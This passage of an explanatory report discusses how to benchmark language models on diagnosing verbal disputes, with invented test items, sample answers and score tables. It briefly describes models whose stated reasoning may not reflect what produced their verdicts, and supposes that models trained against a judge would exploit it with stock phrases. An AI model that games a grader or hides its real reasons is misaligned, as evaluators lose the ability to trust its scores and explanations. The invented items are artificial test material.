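| Verdict | Follows from the test and the findings | Contradicts them or is unconnected to them |

An answer that concludes "wholly verbal" must still propose a candidate and explain why the parties don't disagree about it. Otherwise a model could reach that verdict without searching carefully. The second check also applies here, because two people can appear to agree about a question that they understand differently. Vocabulary exhaustion matters most if the discussion ends at a basic term such as "should" or "conscious". An answer that never reaches such a term can still get both points by saying that the parties have not run out of words and explaining why.

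Graders may divide points differently between the candidate and the second check, much as LMCA's raters differed in how they split strength and centrality. Suppose an answer proposes that the parties disagree about whether a thief is "truly blameworthy". One grader might accept this as a candidate but deduct points for not checking what "blameworthy" means, while another might not count it as a candidate at all. Comparing graders on the two criteria combined would be safer.

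They should also give an overall rating, since an answer can satisfy most of the list and still miss the point of the dispute.

### Three answers about free will

The following item, the answers to it and the panel are all invented:

> Rosa and Karim are discussing a deterministic world. They agree about how people there make decisions, and about when it is right to punish someone to prevent crime. Rosa says these people have free will and some thieves deserve to suffer. Karim says they have no free will and no thief deserves to suffer. Is their dispute wholly verbal, partly verbal or substantive?

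Suppose that six of ten experts answer "partly verbal", three "substantive" and one "wholly verbal". A model gives this answer:

> The disputed term is "free will". A dispute is verbal to the extent that it arises from a disagreement about what a word means. The item doesn't define the term, so I assume Rosa and Karim both mean the control a person needs in order to deserve punishment. Without using the words "free will" or "deserve", they can still disagree about whether a judge should make a thief suffer when this would prevent no crime and help nobody. Rosa would tell the judge to do it and Karim would tell the judge not to, so they are not just using "should" differently, and the dispute is substantive.

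Another model reaches the opposite verdict:

> A dispute is verbal to the extent that it arises from a disagreement about what a word means. The disputed term here is "free will", which the item doesn't define. I assume that Rosa means the ability to act on reasons, and that she says a thief "deserves" to suffer when the suffering would help prevent crime, while Karim means the control that would justify suffering even if it helped nobody. They might disagree about whether a judge should impose suffering that helps nobody, but on my reading both say no. The dispute also doesn't involve a concept too basic to express in other words, because I can state both views without "free will" or "deserve". So the dispute is wholly verbal.

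A third model agrees with most of the panel:

> The free will debate is one of the oldest in philosophy, and most experts accept that it has both semantic and metaphysical dimensions. Rosa and Karim are partly talking past each other about "free will", but they also have a deeper disagreement about how people make decisions. The dispute is therefore partly verbal.

A grader could reasonably award these points:

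| Criterion | "Substantive" | "Wholly verbal" | "Partly verbal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed word | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Parties | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Candidate residual disagreement | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second check | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Vocabulary exhaustion | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Criterion for verbalness | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Verdict | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total (of 14) | 12 | 13 | 3 |

The "substantive" answer relies on the word "should" and doesn't address whether Rosa and Karim could restate their disagreement without it. In the "wholly verbal" answer, both say no to useless suffering, but the answer gives only a partial reason to think they understand the question the same way. The one-point difference between the two totals is not evidence for either verdict. The answers differ because they make different assumptions about Rosa, which both state explicitly.

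The "partly verbal" answer contradicts the item, which says that Rosa and Karim agree about how people make decisions. Its remark about most experts earns no points, in line with LMCA's rule that an appeal to authority adds no strength to a critique. It gets a point for the verdict because a dispute with both a verbal source and another source would be partly verbal. Under a majority vote, however, it would be the only one of the three answers to score. It would also be closest to the panel's shares, with a Manhattan distance of 0.8, compared with 1.4 for "substantive" and 1.8 for "wholly verbal".

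### Whose standards do the ratings reflect?

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the first version of LMCA and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the second, so a high score mainly shows that a model can predict her judgment. Other researchers have already begun to rely on the benchmark. For example, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used it in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* to look for side effects of training models to avoid risk.

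Her colleagues gave broadly similar ratings. On the critiques they shared with her, three other raters had average losses of 0.139, 0.151 and 0.159 against her first ratings, while GPT-5's losses on the same three sets were between 0.204 and 0.211. But these colleagues designed the dataset together, so their agreement can't show whether a philosopher with different training would give similar scores. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

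Judgments about whether a dispute is verbal need a more varied set of graders. A grader who thinks that only the narrow criterion makes sense might give a low mark to any answer that applies the broad one, although under the rubric the mark should depend only on whether the answer states its criterion and follows it. At least one grader who prefers the narrow criterion and at least one who prefers the broad one should mark every answer, and the two groups' scores should be published separately.

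### Can graders ignore their own verdict?

Raters' own views about a conclusion also affect how they rate arguments for it. Under LMCA's rubric, raters are meant to combine their own sense of what is intuitive with a guess about what most people would find intuitive. Cooper and colleagues say that their own intuitions still influenced the ratings, and that people's intuitions about an example are often closely related to the conclusion they favour. A critique can also simply deny a contentious claim that the position depends on, so raters can't judge the critique's strength without taking a side. Cooper and colleagues found this a much smaller source of disagreement than differences of interpretation.

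Graders' own views might influence scores more when the judgment is about whether a dispute is verbal. A grader's decision to give an answer two points for vocabulary exhaustion could depend on whether the grader thinks "should" expresses a basic concept, which is often what the experts disagree about. The rubric limits this problem by giving points for considering the possibility of exhaustion and offering a reason, whatever the answer concludes. A grader who finds the reason absurd will still be tempted to withhold a point.

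A benchmark could measure this bias. Suppose graders who favour "substantive" give Rosa and Karim's three answers totals of 12, 10 and 3, and graders who favour "wholly verbal" give them 9, 13 and 3. Each group scores the answer it disagrees with three points lower than the other group does, but both score the "partly verbal" answer far below the other two. The rubric would then be good enough to separate careful answers from careless ones, but not to rank two careful answers with opposite verdicts.

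### Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the verdict?

A model might settle on a verdict first and then write a plausible defence of it. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, studied this using 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. For each dilemma, they separated the reasoning a model produced before its verdict from the justification it gave afterwards. A judge model then classified the main type of argument in each text, such as an argument from consequences or from analogy, and asked the critical questions that go with that type. Two judge models scored the replies on whether the claims were believable, relevant and sufficient.

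Henselmans and colleagues found that, for every model they analysed, the type of argument differed between the reasoning and the justification on at least 20% of the dilemmas. Some of these differences may be classification errors, since one model did all the classifying. Two of the models provided only a summary of their reasoning, and the researchers excluded GPT-5.4 from this comparison because its reasoning was encrypted. A difference also doesn't prove rationalisation, because a person can be convinced by one good argument and present another. But the researchers also cite earlier experiments in which a planted bias influenced models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning.

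A rubric therefore grades what a model has written, not how it reached its verdict. Such a grade can't tell us how the model will diagnose the next dispute, but it is enough for a reader who wants an argument to check, because whether the argument about Rosa and Karim is sound doesn't depend on what caused the model to write it.

The critical questions would be useful in any case for scoring judgments about verbalness. A grader could ask the model that answered "substantive" what it would say if Rosa used "deserve" to mean only that punishment prevents crime. A model that reasoned from its stated assumption should answer easily, while one that memorised the form of a good diagnosis might struggle.

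### Are model judges too lenient?

Expert graders are slow and expensive. Even for short texts, each LMCA rating takes about 5 to 15 minutes, so a large benchmark would probably use a model judge for most of the grading. But model judges can be too lenient. Claude Opus 4 gave a score of 0.9 to a worthless critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument, and Opus 4.5 readily accepted counterexamples that people rejected.

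Agreement between judges can be misleading. Henselmans and colleagues' two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence failed, but both were models, and two lenient judges can agree by passing nearly everything. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) compared their judge with a person and found only moderate agreement (kappa of about 0.52). The task was to recover the premises or the conclusion of arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

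Their judge could also mark a model down for something other than its reasoning. If the reference answer was that deception and breaking promises are wrong, and a model listed these as two separate claims, the judge matched neither and the model scored zero. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to list raised its score on recovering premises from 0.510 to 0.662. A verbalness judge could make the same kind of error if a model stated one residual disagreement in two sentences. The benchmark should show models the rubric so that they don't lose marks for failing to guess what the grader wants, even though this makes it easier to write an answer that mentions every criterion without much thought.

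*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, measured leniency directly and tried to reduce it. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, to rate LMCA critiques with a single digit from 0 to 9, and took the average of the digits weighted by the probability the model gave each. They then trained it to put most of its probability near the expert's rating, and tested it on critiques it had not seen. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports these results for critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

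| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored at least 0.9 before training | Scored at least 0.9 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge overrated both groups, especially the models. It may have given high scores to fluent, confident writing even when the argument was poor. Another possible explanation is that LMCA used model judges to select many of its model-written critiques, partly to find ones that the judges scored wrongly. The 29% may therefore overstate how often this judge would overrate an ordinary bad answer.

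The judge might have learned only to recognise the style of model-written critiques, since these are disproportionately weak in LMCA. The researchers tested this by having the critiques reworded, and the trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one. It did worse than the untrained judge on Mandarin translations in two of five trials, possibly because the researchers stopped training too early. In one of the other trials, longer training on only 262 rated critiques cut the ranking error from 0.098 before training to 0.055 on the Mandarin translations, and from 0.111 to 0.053 on the English critiques. A few hundred expert-graded diagnoses might be enough to train a judge of whether disputes are verbal, though nobody has tried.

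A judge may improve even without training if it sees graded examples. Cooper and colleagues report that a model rates new arguments fairly accurately when they show it the rubric and the existing rated arguments against the same position. In the case of Rosa and Karim, the judge could read the three graded answers before marking a fourth.

A benchmark that uses a model judge should report the share of worthless answers that the judge rates highly, because LMCA's correlation score can hide leniency. If a judge halved every expert rating and added 0.5, its ratings would correlate perfectly with the experts', but the worst possible answer would get 0.5. Answers like the third one about Rosa and Karim would make good test cases because they sound knowledgeable and reach a popular verdict.

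The trained judge has not yet scored critiques written to fool it. The researchers hope to use such judges to train other models to reason better, and they expect those models to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A model trained against the verbalness rubric could learn to write "I assume both parties understand this question in the same way" in every answer, and a judge that gave points for the sentence would be rewarding a stock phrase instead of reasoning about the dispute.

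## Tests that do not depend on the experts' verdicts

Part of a benchmark can do without a panel of experts. Its writer can invent disputes whose labels follow from a stated criterion, or check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other.

### Constructed disputes

In a constructed dispute, the writer stipulates what each speaker means by the disputed word, which facts the speakers agree on and, where it matters, why they disagree. The specified item about Lena and Tomas is an example. Anyone who accepts the stipulations and the criterion can work out the label, so a second reader only has to look for gaps in the item.

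One such item is weak evidence, because a model might guess the label from the topic or the tone. Chalmers points out that the same sentence can give rise to either kind of dispute, so a test could use a minimal pair. The two items share the disputed sentence and everything the speakers say aloud, but differ in what the speakers agree about, which changes the right diagnosis.

The following pair, with a third version added, is invented. All three versions begin with the same conversation:

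> Priya says, "Marta is a vegetarian." Owen replies, "No, she isn't. I have lunch with her every week." Priya says, "So do I, and she is."

They continue differently:

> Version A: Priya and Owen agree that Marta eats fish but no other meat. Priya uses "vegetarian" to mean someone who eats no meat except perhaps fish. Owen uses it to mean someone who eats no meat, including fish. Neither is trying to match other people's use of the word.

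> Version B: Priya and Owen both use "vegetarian" to mean someone who eats neither meat nor fish. They agree that Marta eats no meat, but Priya believes Marta has given up fish and Owen believes she still eats it.

> Version C: Priya and Owen agree that Marta eats fish but no other meat. Both intend "vegetarian" to have its ordinary English meaning, and the word has only one. Priya read in a cookbook that the word covers people who eat fish, and Owen read in another that it doesn't. This is the only reason they disagree about whether Marta is a vegetarian.

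| Version | Narrow criterion | Broad criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wholly verbal | Wholly verbal |
| B | Substantive | Substantive |
| C | Substantive | Wholly verbal |

If Priya and Owen can't use the word "vegetarian", they have nothing left to dispute in version A, but in version B they can still argue about whether Marta eats fish. Version C is like the deferential squirrel case, since Priya asserts the proposition that Owen denies, but they disagree only because of what they read about a word.

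The last sentence of version C is meant to block the objection from the order of explanation, which came up in the case of Ines and Paul. Chalmers thinks a disagreement about meaning can at least sometimes generate a dispute between deferring speakers, and version C is such a case because of the cookbooks.

A model should diagnose each version under each criterion, which makes six answers. A model that always applies the same criterion, whether broad or narrow, still gets five right regardless of the instructions. A benchmark should therefore give credit only if all six are right, which a model that picked labels at random would achieve about once in 729 attempts.

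Writers need several ways to build the third version, or models may learn to recognize it by the phrase "ordinary English meaning". Chalmers's example of Sue's false statement is one alternative. Another comes from the theory that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. Two people who accept this theory could agree on a man's exact height but disagree about whether he is tall. If "tall" has the same meaning for both, their dispute is not narrowly verbal, but Chalmers counts it as broadly verbal.

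"Partly verbal" items are harder to construct. Suppose Priya and Owen attach the meanings from version A to "vegetarian" and have the beliefs from version B. Their dispute would then have the same structure as the one over chess, and experts applying the broad criterion could reasonably disagree about how to classify it. Under the narrow criterion, as worded for the chess item, it is clearly "partly verbal". Until someone words the broad criterion as precisely, scores based on it should exclude such items.

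### Disagreement hidden behind agreement

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, built a large set of dialogues to study verbal agreement, the reverse of a verbal dispute. The conversations end in apparent agreement, but the participants have understood something differently. In one example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging it. The engineer agrees and spends a week on modern PyTorch, but the lead meant an old codebase written in Lua-Torch.

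The IoA-Suite benchmark has 300 test dialogues. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 first invented two participants with public job profiles, private goals and unstated assumptions. It then chose two to four points on which they differed without realising it, at least one of them about a shared term, and wrote a dialogue in which neither participant spelled out their interpretation. Because the model chose the differences before writing the dialogue, nobody had to judge afterwards whether the participants disagreed.

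The model under test sees only the transcript and the public profiles. In one condition, it names the hidden disagreements directly. In the other, it writes multiple-choice questions, and another model answers them separately as each participant, using that participant's private goals and assumptions. Different answers indicate a possible disagreement, and GPT-5.4 then checks that each difference is genuine, unstated in the dialogue and not a repeat.

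In the question-writing condition, precision (P) is the share of the model's questions that reveal a planted disagreement, leaving out questions that reveal a genuine but unplanted one. Recall (R) is the share of planted disagreements that the questions reveal. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either number is low. A model with perfect precision and a recall of 10% has an F1 of only 18%. GPT-5.4 did much better when it wrote questions:

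| GPT-5.4's task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the disagreements | 29.6% | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| Write questions for the participants | 44.7% | 57.7% | 49.5% |

None of the other eight models scored higher than 49.5%, though a small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task reached 51.8%. Every model scored higher when it wrote questions. This may be partly because writing questions is easier, since a question can reveal a disagreement that the model never identified.

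Information about the participants made a larger difference. GPT-5.4's F1 rose to 82.0% when Liu and colleagues showed it the participants' private goals and assumptions. Scores on verbalness items probably also depend on such information, so a benchmark should report separate scores for items that specify what the speakers mean and items where the model must infer it.

Only 24.2% of the planted disagreements were definitional, with participants using the same term for different things. In others, they had different standards for success or different ideas of what a task included. The boundary between these types is open to dispute. If two people agree that a program must be "fast enough", but one would accept two seconds and the other wants one second, they could have different standards or mean different things by the phrase.

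Looking for ambiguous words worked poorly. When GPT-5.4 picked the four most ambiguous expressions in each dialogue and wrote questions about them, its F1 fell to 9.7%. It often listed general senses of a word and put both participants' interpretations under the same option. Gemini 3.1 Pro separated the interpretations more often and scored 39.9%, close to its usual 43.0%. A model that diagnoses verbal disputes must likewise find the specific difference between two speakers' interpretations, which a dictionary may not list.

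The dialogues are somewhat artificial. Two doctoral students rated the naturalness of 60 of them at an average of 2.39 out of 3. But Liu and colleagues also tested their trained model on 18 real meetings with 43 participants. Its questions revealed an average of 2.89 unspoken disagreements per meeting, which the participants confirmed. About 18% of all confirmed disagreements in the study, including those found by two other models, were definitional.

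Nobody appears to have used this technique on verbal disputes, but it would automate much of the method of elimination. A model could write questions for Priya and Owen that avoid the word "vegetarian". Both would give the same answer to "Does Marta eat fish?" in version A and different answers in version B. Because the writer has stipulated what they believe, a grader can check which questions they should answer differently. They might also disagree about whether Marta cooks well, so the grader would still have to check that a disagreement is part of the original dispute.

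Even when speakers say openly that a word is causing trouble, their remarks can be hard to detect. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2025), in *Toward the Automatic Detection of Word Meaning Negotiation Indicators in Conversation*, looked for remarks that question or challenge a word's meaning in phone calls, other recorded speech and Reddit debates. Their best trained model had an F1 of 0.49. Three open language models, given instructions but no training for the task, scored at most 0.12. These were fairly weak models, and only 98 of the 4,410 test remarks were genuine cases, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

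The study's decoys are still useful for designing tests. In some of them, people were asking which thing a speaker had referred to, or what a whole remark meant, rather than what a word meant. A verbalness benchmark could include a decoy in which Priya and Owen define "vegetarian" differently but disagree about whether Marta is one only because Owen thinks she eats steak. Both definitions exclude people who eat steak, so under the broad criterion the difference in meaning is irrelevant and the dispute is substantive.

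### Disagreements between models and databases

Allen and Groth (2025), in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, propose a test that comes closer to measuring whether a dispute is verbal. It compares a language model with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. Allen and Groth suggest that when a model rejects a triple, the cause may be a difference in the meaning of one of the words, rather than the factual error that researchers usually assume.

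A pilot in July 2024 used 250 triples from Wikidata and nine language models. Each model read a Wikipedia summary, decided whether the matching triple was true and gave its reasons. GPT-4o then judged whether those reasons showed a disagreement about meaning. On average, the models rejected 24.6% of the triples, and GPT-4o found a disagreement about meaning in 9.7% of all triples, with rates ranging from 4.0% for GPT-4o itself to 26.4% for a small Mistral model. If GPT-4o's judgments were right, about two fifths of the apparent factual errors involved a disagreement about meaning.

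The published examples show why that is uncertain. Claude 3 Haiku rejected the triple stating that chocolate is made from sugar, partly because sugar is not a primary ingredient. That is plausibly a disagreement about "made from". It also rejected the triple stating that Mary II followed James II of England, because Mary "replaced" him and so did not immediately follow him. Allen and Groth interpret this as a disagreement about "followed by", but it could be bad reasoning, since a monarch's replacement is normally the next monarch. They acknowledge that GPT-4o may have confused disagreements about meaning with other errors and that no human checked its judgments.

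In the planned full benchmark, people would label each case as agreement, factual disagreement or metalinguistic disagreement, which means a disagreement about meaning. The benchmark would include clear cases without any disagreement about meaning, to catch false alarms, and harder ones involving words such as "tall". It would have no label for partly verbal disputes, and its labels would again depend on human verdicts. Also, a database can't be questioned about the meaning of "made from", whereas the writer of a constructed dispute can specify what both speakers mean.

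### Consistency tests

Even when nobody knows the correct label, a grader can check whether a model's answers fit together:

| Change or follow-up question | What a consistent model does |
|---|---|
| Swap the speakers' names, or describe Owen's view before Priya's | Keeps its verdict |
| Reword the item without changing what the speakers mean or believe | Keeps its verdict |
| List the three labels in a different order | Keeps its verdict |
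| Ask what remains of the dispute without the disputed word | Names nothing that belongs to the dispute if its verdict was "wholly verbal" |
| Ask for the probability of "wholly verbal", then of "wholly or partly verbal" | Gives the second at least as high a probability as the first |

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, uses similar changes in a test called AA-Symmetry. The company asks models 120 questions with the options reordered, the labels swapped or a yes-or-no question negated, and measures how stable their probabilities are. A verbalness test should also include some questions repeated unchanged. If a model gives "wholly verbal" a probability of 0.9 before the names are swapped and 0.7 afterwards, the drop matters only if it is larger than the usual difference between answers to the repeated questions.

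Rewording needs care. In interviews reported in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), several philosophers found that they could easily talk models into contradicting themselves, and one was wary of using models because trivial changes to a prompt seemed to alter the answers. These complaints concern much older models, but the paper also notes that a change that looks trivial to a layperson can shift the meaning for a philosopher. For example, if someone reworded version A so that "vegetarian" meant eating no animal products, Priya and Owen might have to argue about whether Marta drinks milk.

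The test for residual disagreement can also wrongly mark an answer as inconsistent. In the chess dispute, a model could answer "wholly verbal" and still mention that Ana and Ben disagree about whether tournament chess is physically demanding. These answers are inconsistent only if the model also treats this disagreement as part of the dispute over whether chess is a sport. The grader should ask separately whether it is part of that dispute before marking the answer as inconsistent.

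The closest large test of this kind is ACCoRD, the consistency benchmark in Cooper and colleagues' index of conceptual reasoning. It asks for probabilities or rankings of preferences on conceptual questions and checks whether they are logically compatible. For example, if one instance of a model gives the probability of A and another gives the probability of A and B together, the first number should be at least as high as the second:

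P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, and an automated process checked them. Cooper and colleagues reviewed and approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards the index. A score of 100 means perfect consistency. In August 2026 the highest-scoring models were well below that, although models had nearly reached the maximum on the index's decision theory questions. Cooper and colleagues think that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, that is a good reason not to trust its reasoning about those questions by default.

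A similar constraint could link the narrow and broad criteria. Chalmers thinks it plausible that people in a narrowly verbal dispute also disagree about a word's meaning, which would make the dispute broadly verbal too. On that assumption, a model should assign a dispute no higher probability of being verbal under the narrow criterion than under the broad one. Cohnitz doubts that speakers always have beliefs about meaning, so the test would have to state the assumption.

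A grader could also compare a model's general principles with its verdicts on particular cases. *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2025) automatically generates tests in which a rule for all surgeons must also hold for cardiac surgeons. Similarly, if a model's principle is that a dispute is wholly verbal when people agree on everything except how to use a word, its verdict on Priya and Owen in version A should follow that principle.

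These tests may need to be difficult to be useful. According to *LogiConBench*, the best models already score above 95% on older tests of logical consistency, but still struggle when a test combines logical rules in more complicated ways.

### Consistent but wrong

A model that answers "partly verbal" to every item will pass every test in which the verdict should stay the same. It will fail on minimal pairs, where the right verdict changes. Minimal pairs may not detect a model that calls a dispute wholly verbal whenever the speakers' definitions differ. A model could apply that rule consistently and answer versions A and B correctly, but under the broad criterion the rule gives the wrong answer about the steak.

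A model's answer can also match its stated reason when both are wrong. *PotARCin* (2026) asks models to state the rule behind a grid puzzle, then compares the rule with their other answers. GPT-5.4's classifications of proposed solutions matched its stated rule 93.6% of the time on one set of puzzles and 68.4% on another. When it had to produce exact grids under a constraint, the figures were 77.0% and 37.8%. *PotARCin* warns that when the stated rule is wrong, a mismatch doesn't show whether the model used the correct rule. Likewise, a model might misstate the broad criterion but apply it correctly, so a grader should check the stated criterion before comparing it with the verdict.

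A model that succeeds on constructed disputes may not succeed on contested ones. The vegetarian items include an explanation of what each speaker means, and the speakers can avoid the disputed word by just discussing what Marta eats. Items about van Inwagen and Fischer, or about whether mice are conscious, have neither advantage.

A benchmark could test part of this gap by gradually removing stipulations. An item could report that Priya calls her brother a vegetarian although she knows he eats fish, instead of defining her term. A harder item could quote philosophers who define their terms explicitly. If a model stayed accurate at each stage, we would have more reason to trust it on the next.

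Any stipulation that settled whether the dispute about mouse consciousness is verbal would take a side, but a consistency test can still expose a bad diagnosis. If a model calls the dispute substantive when the item describes the believer first, but wholly verbal when it describes the sceptic first, neither verdict is reliable, whichever experts are right.
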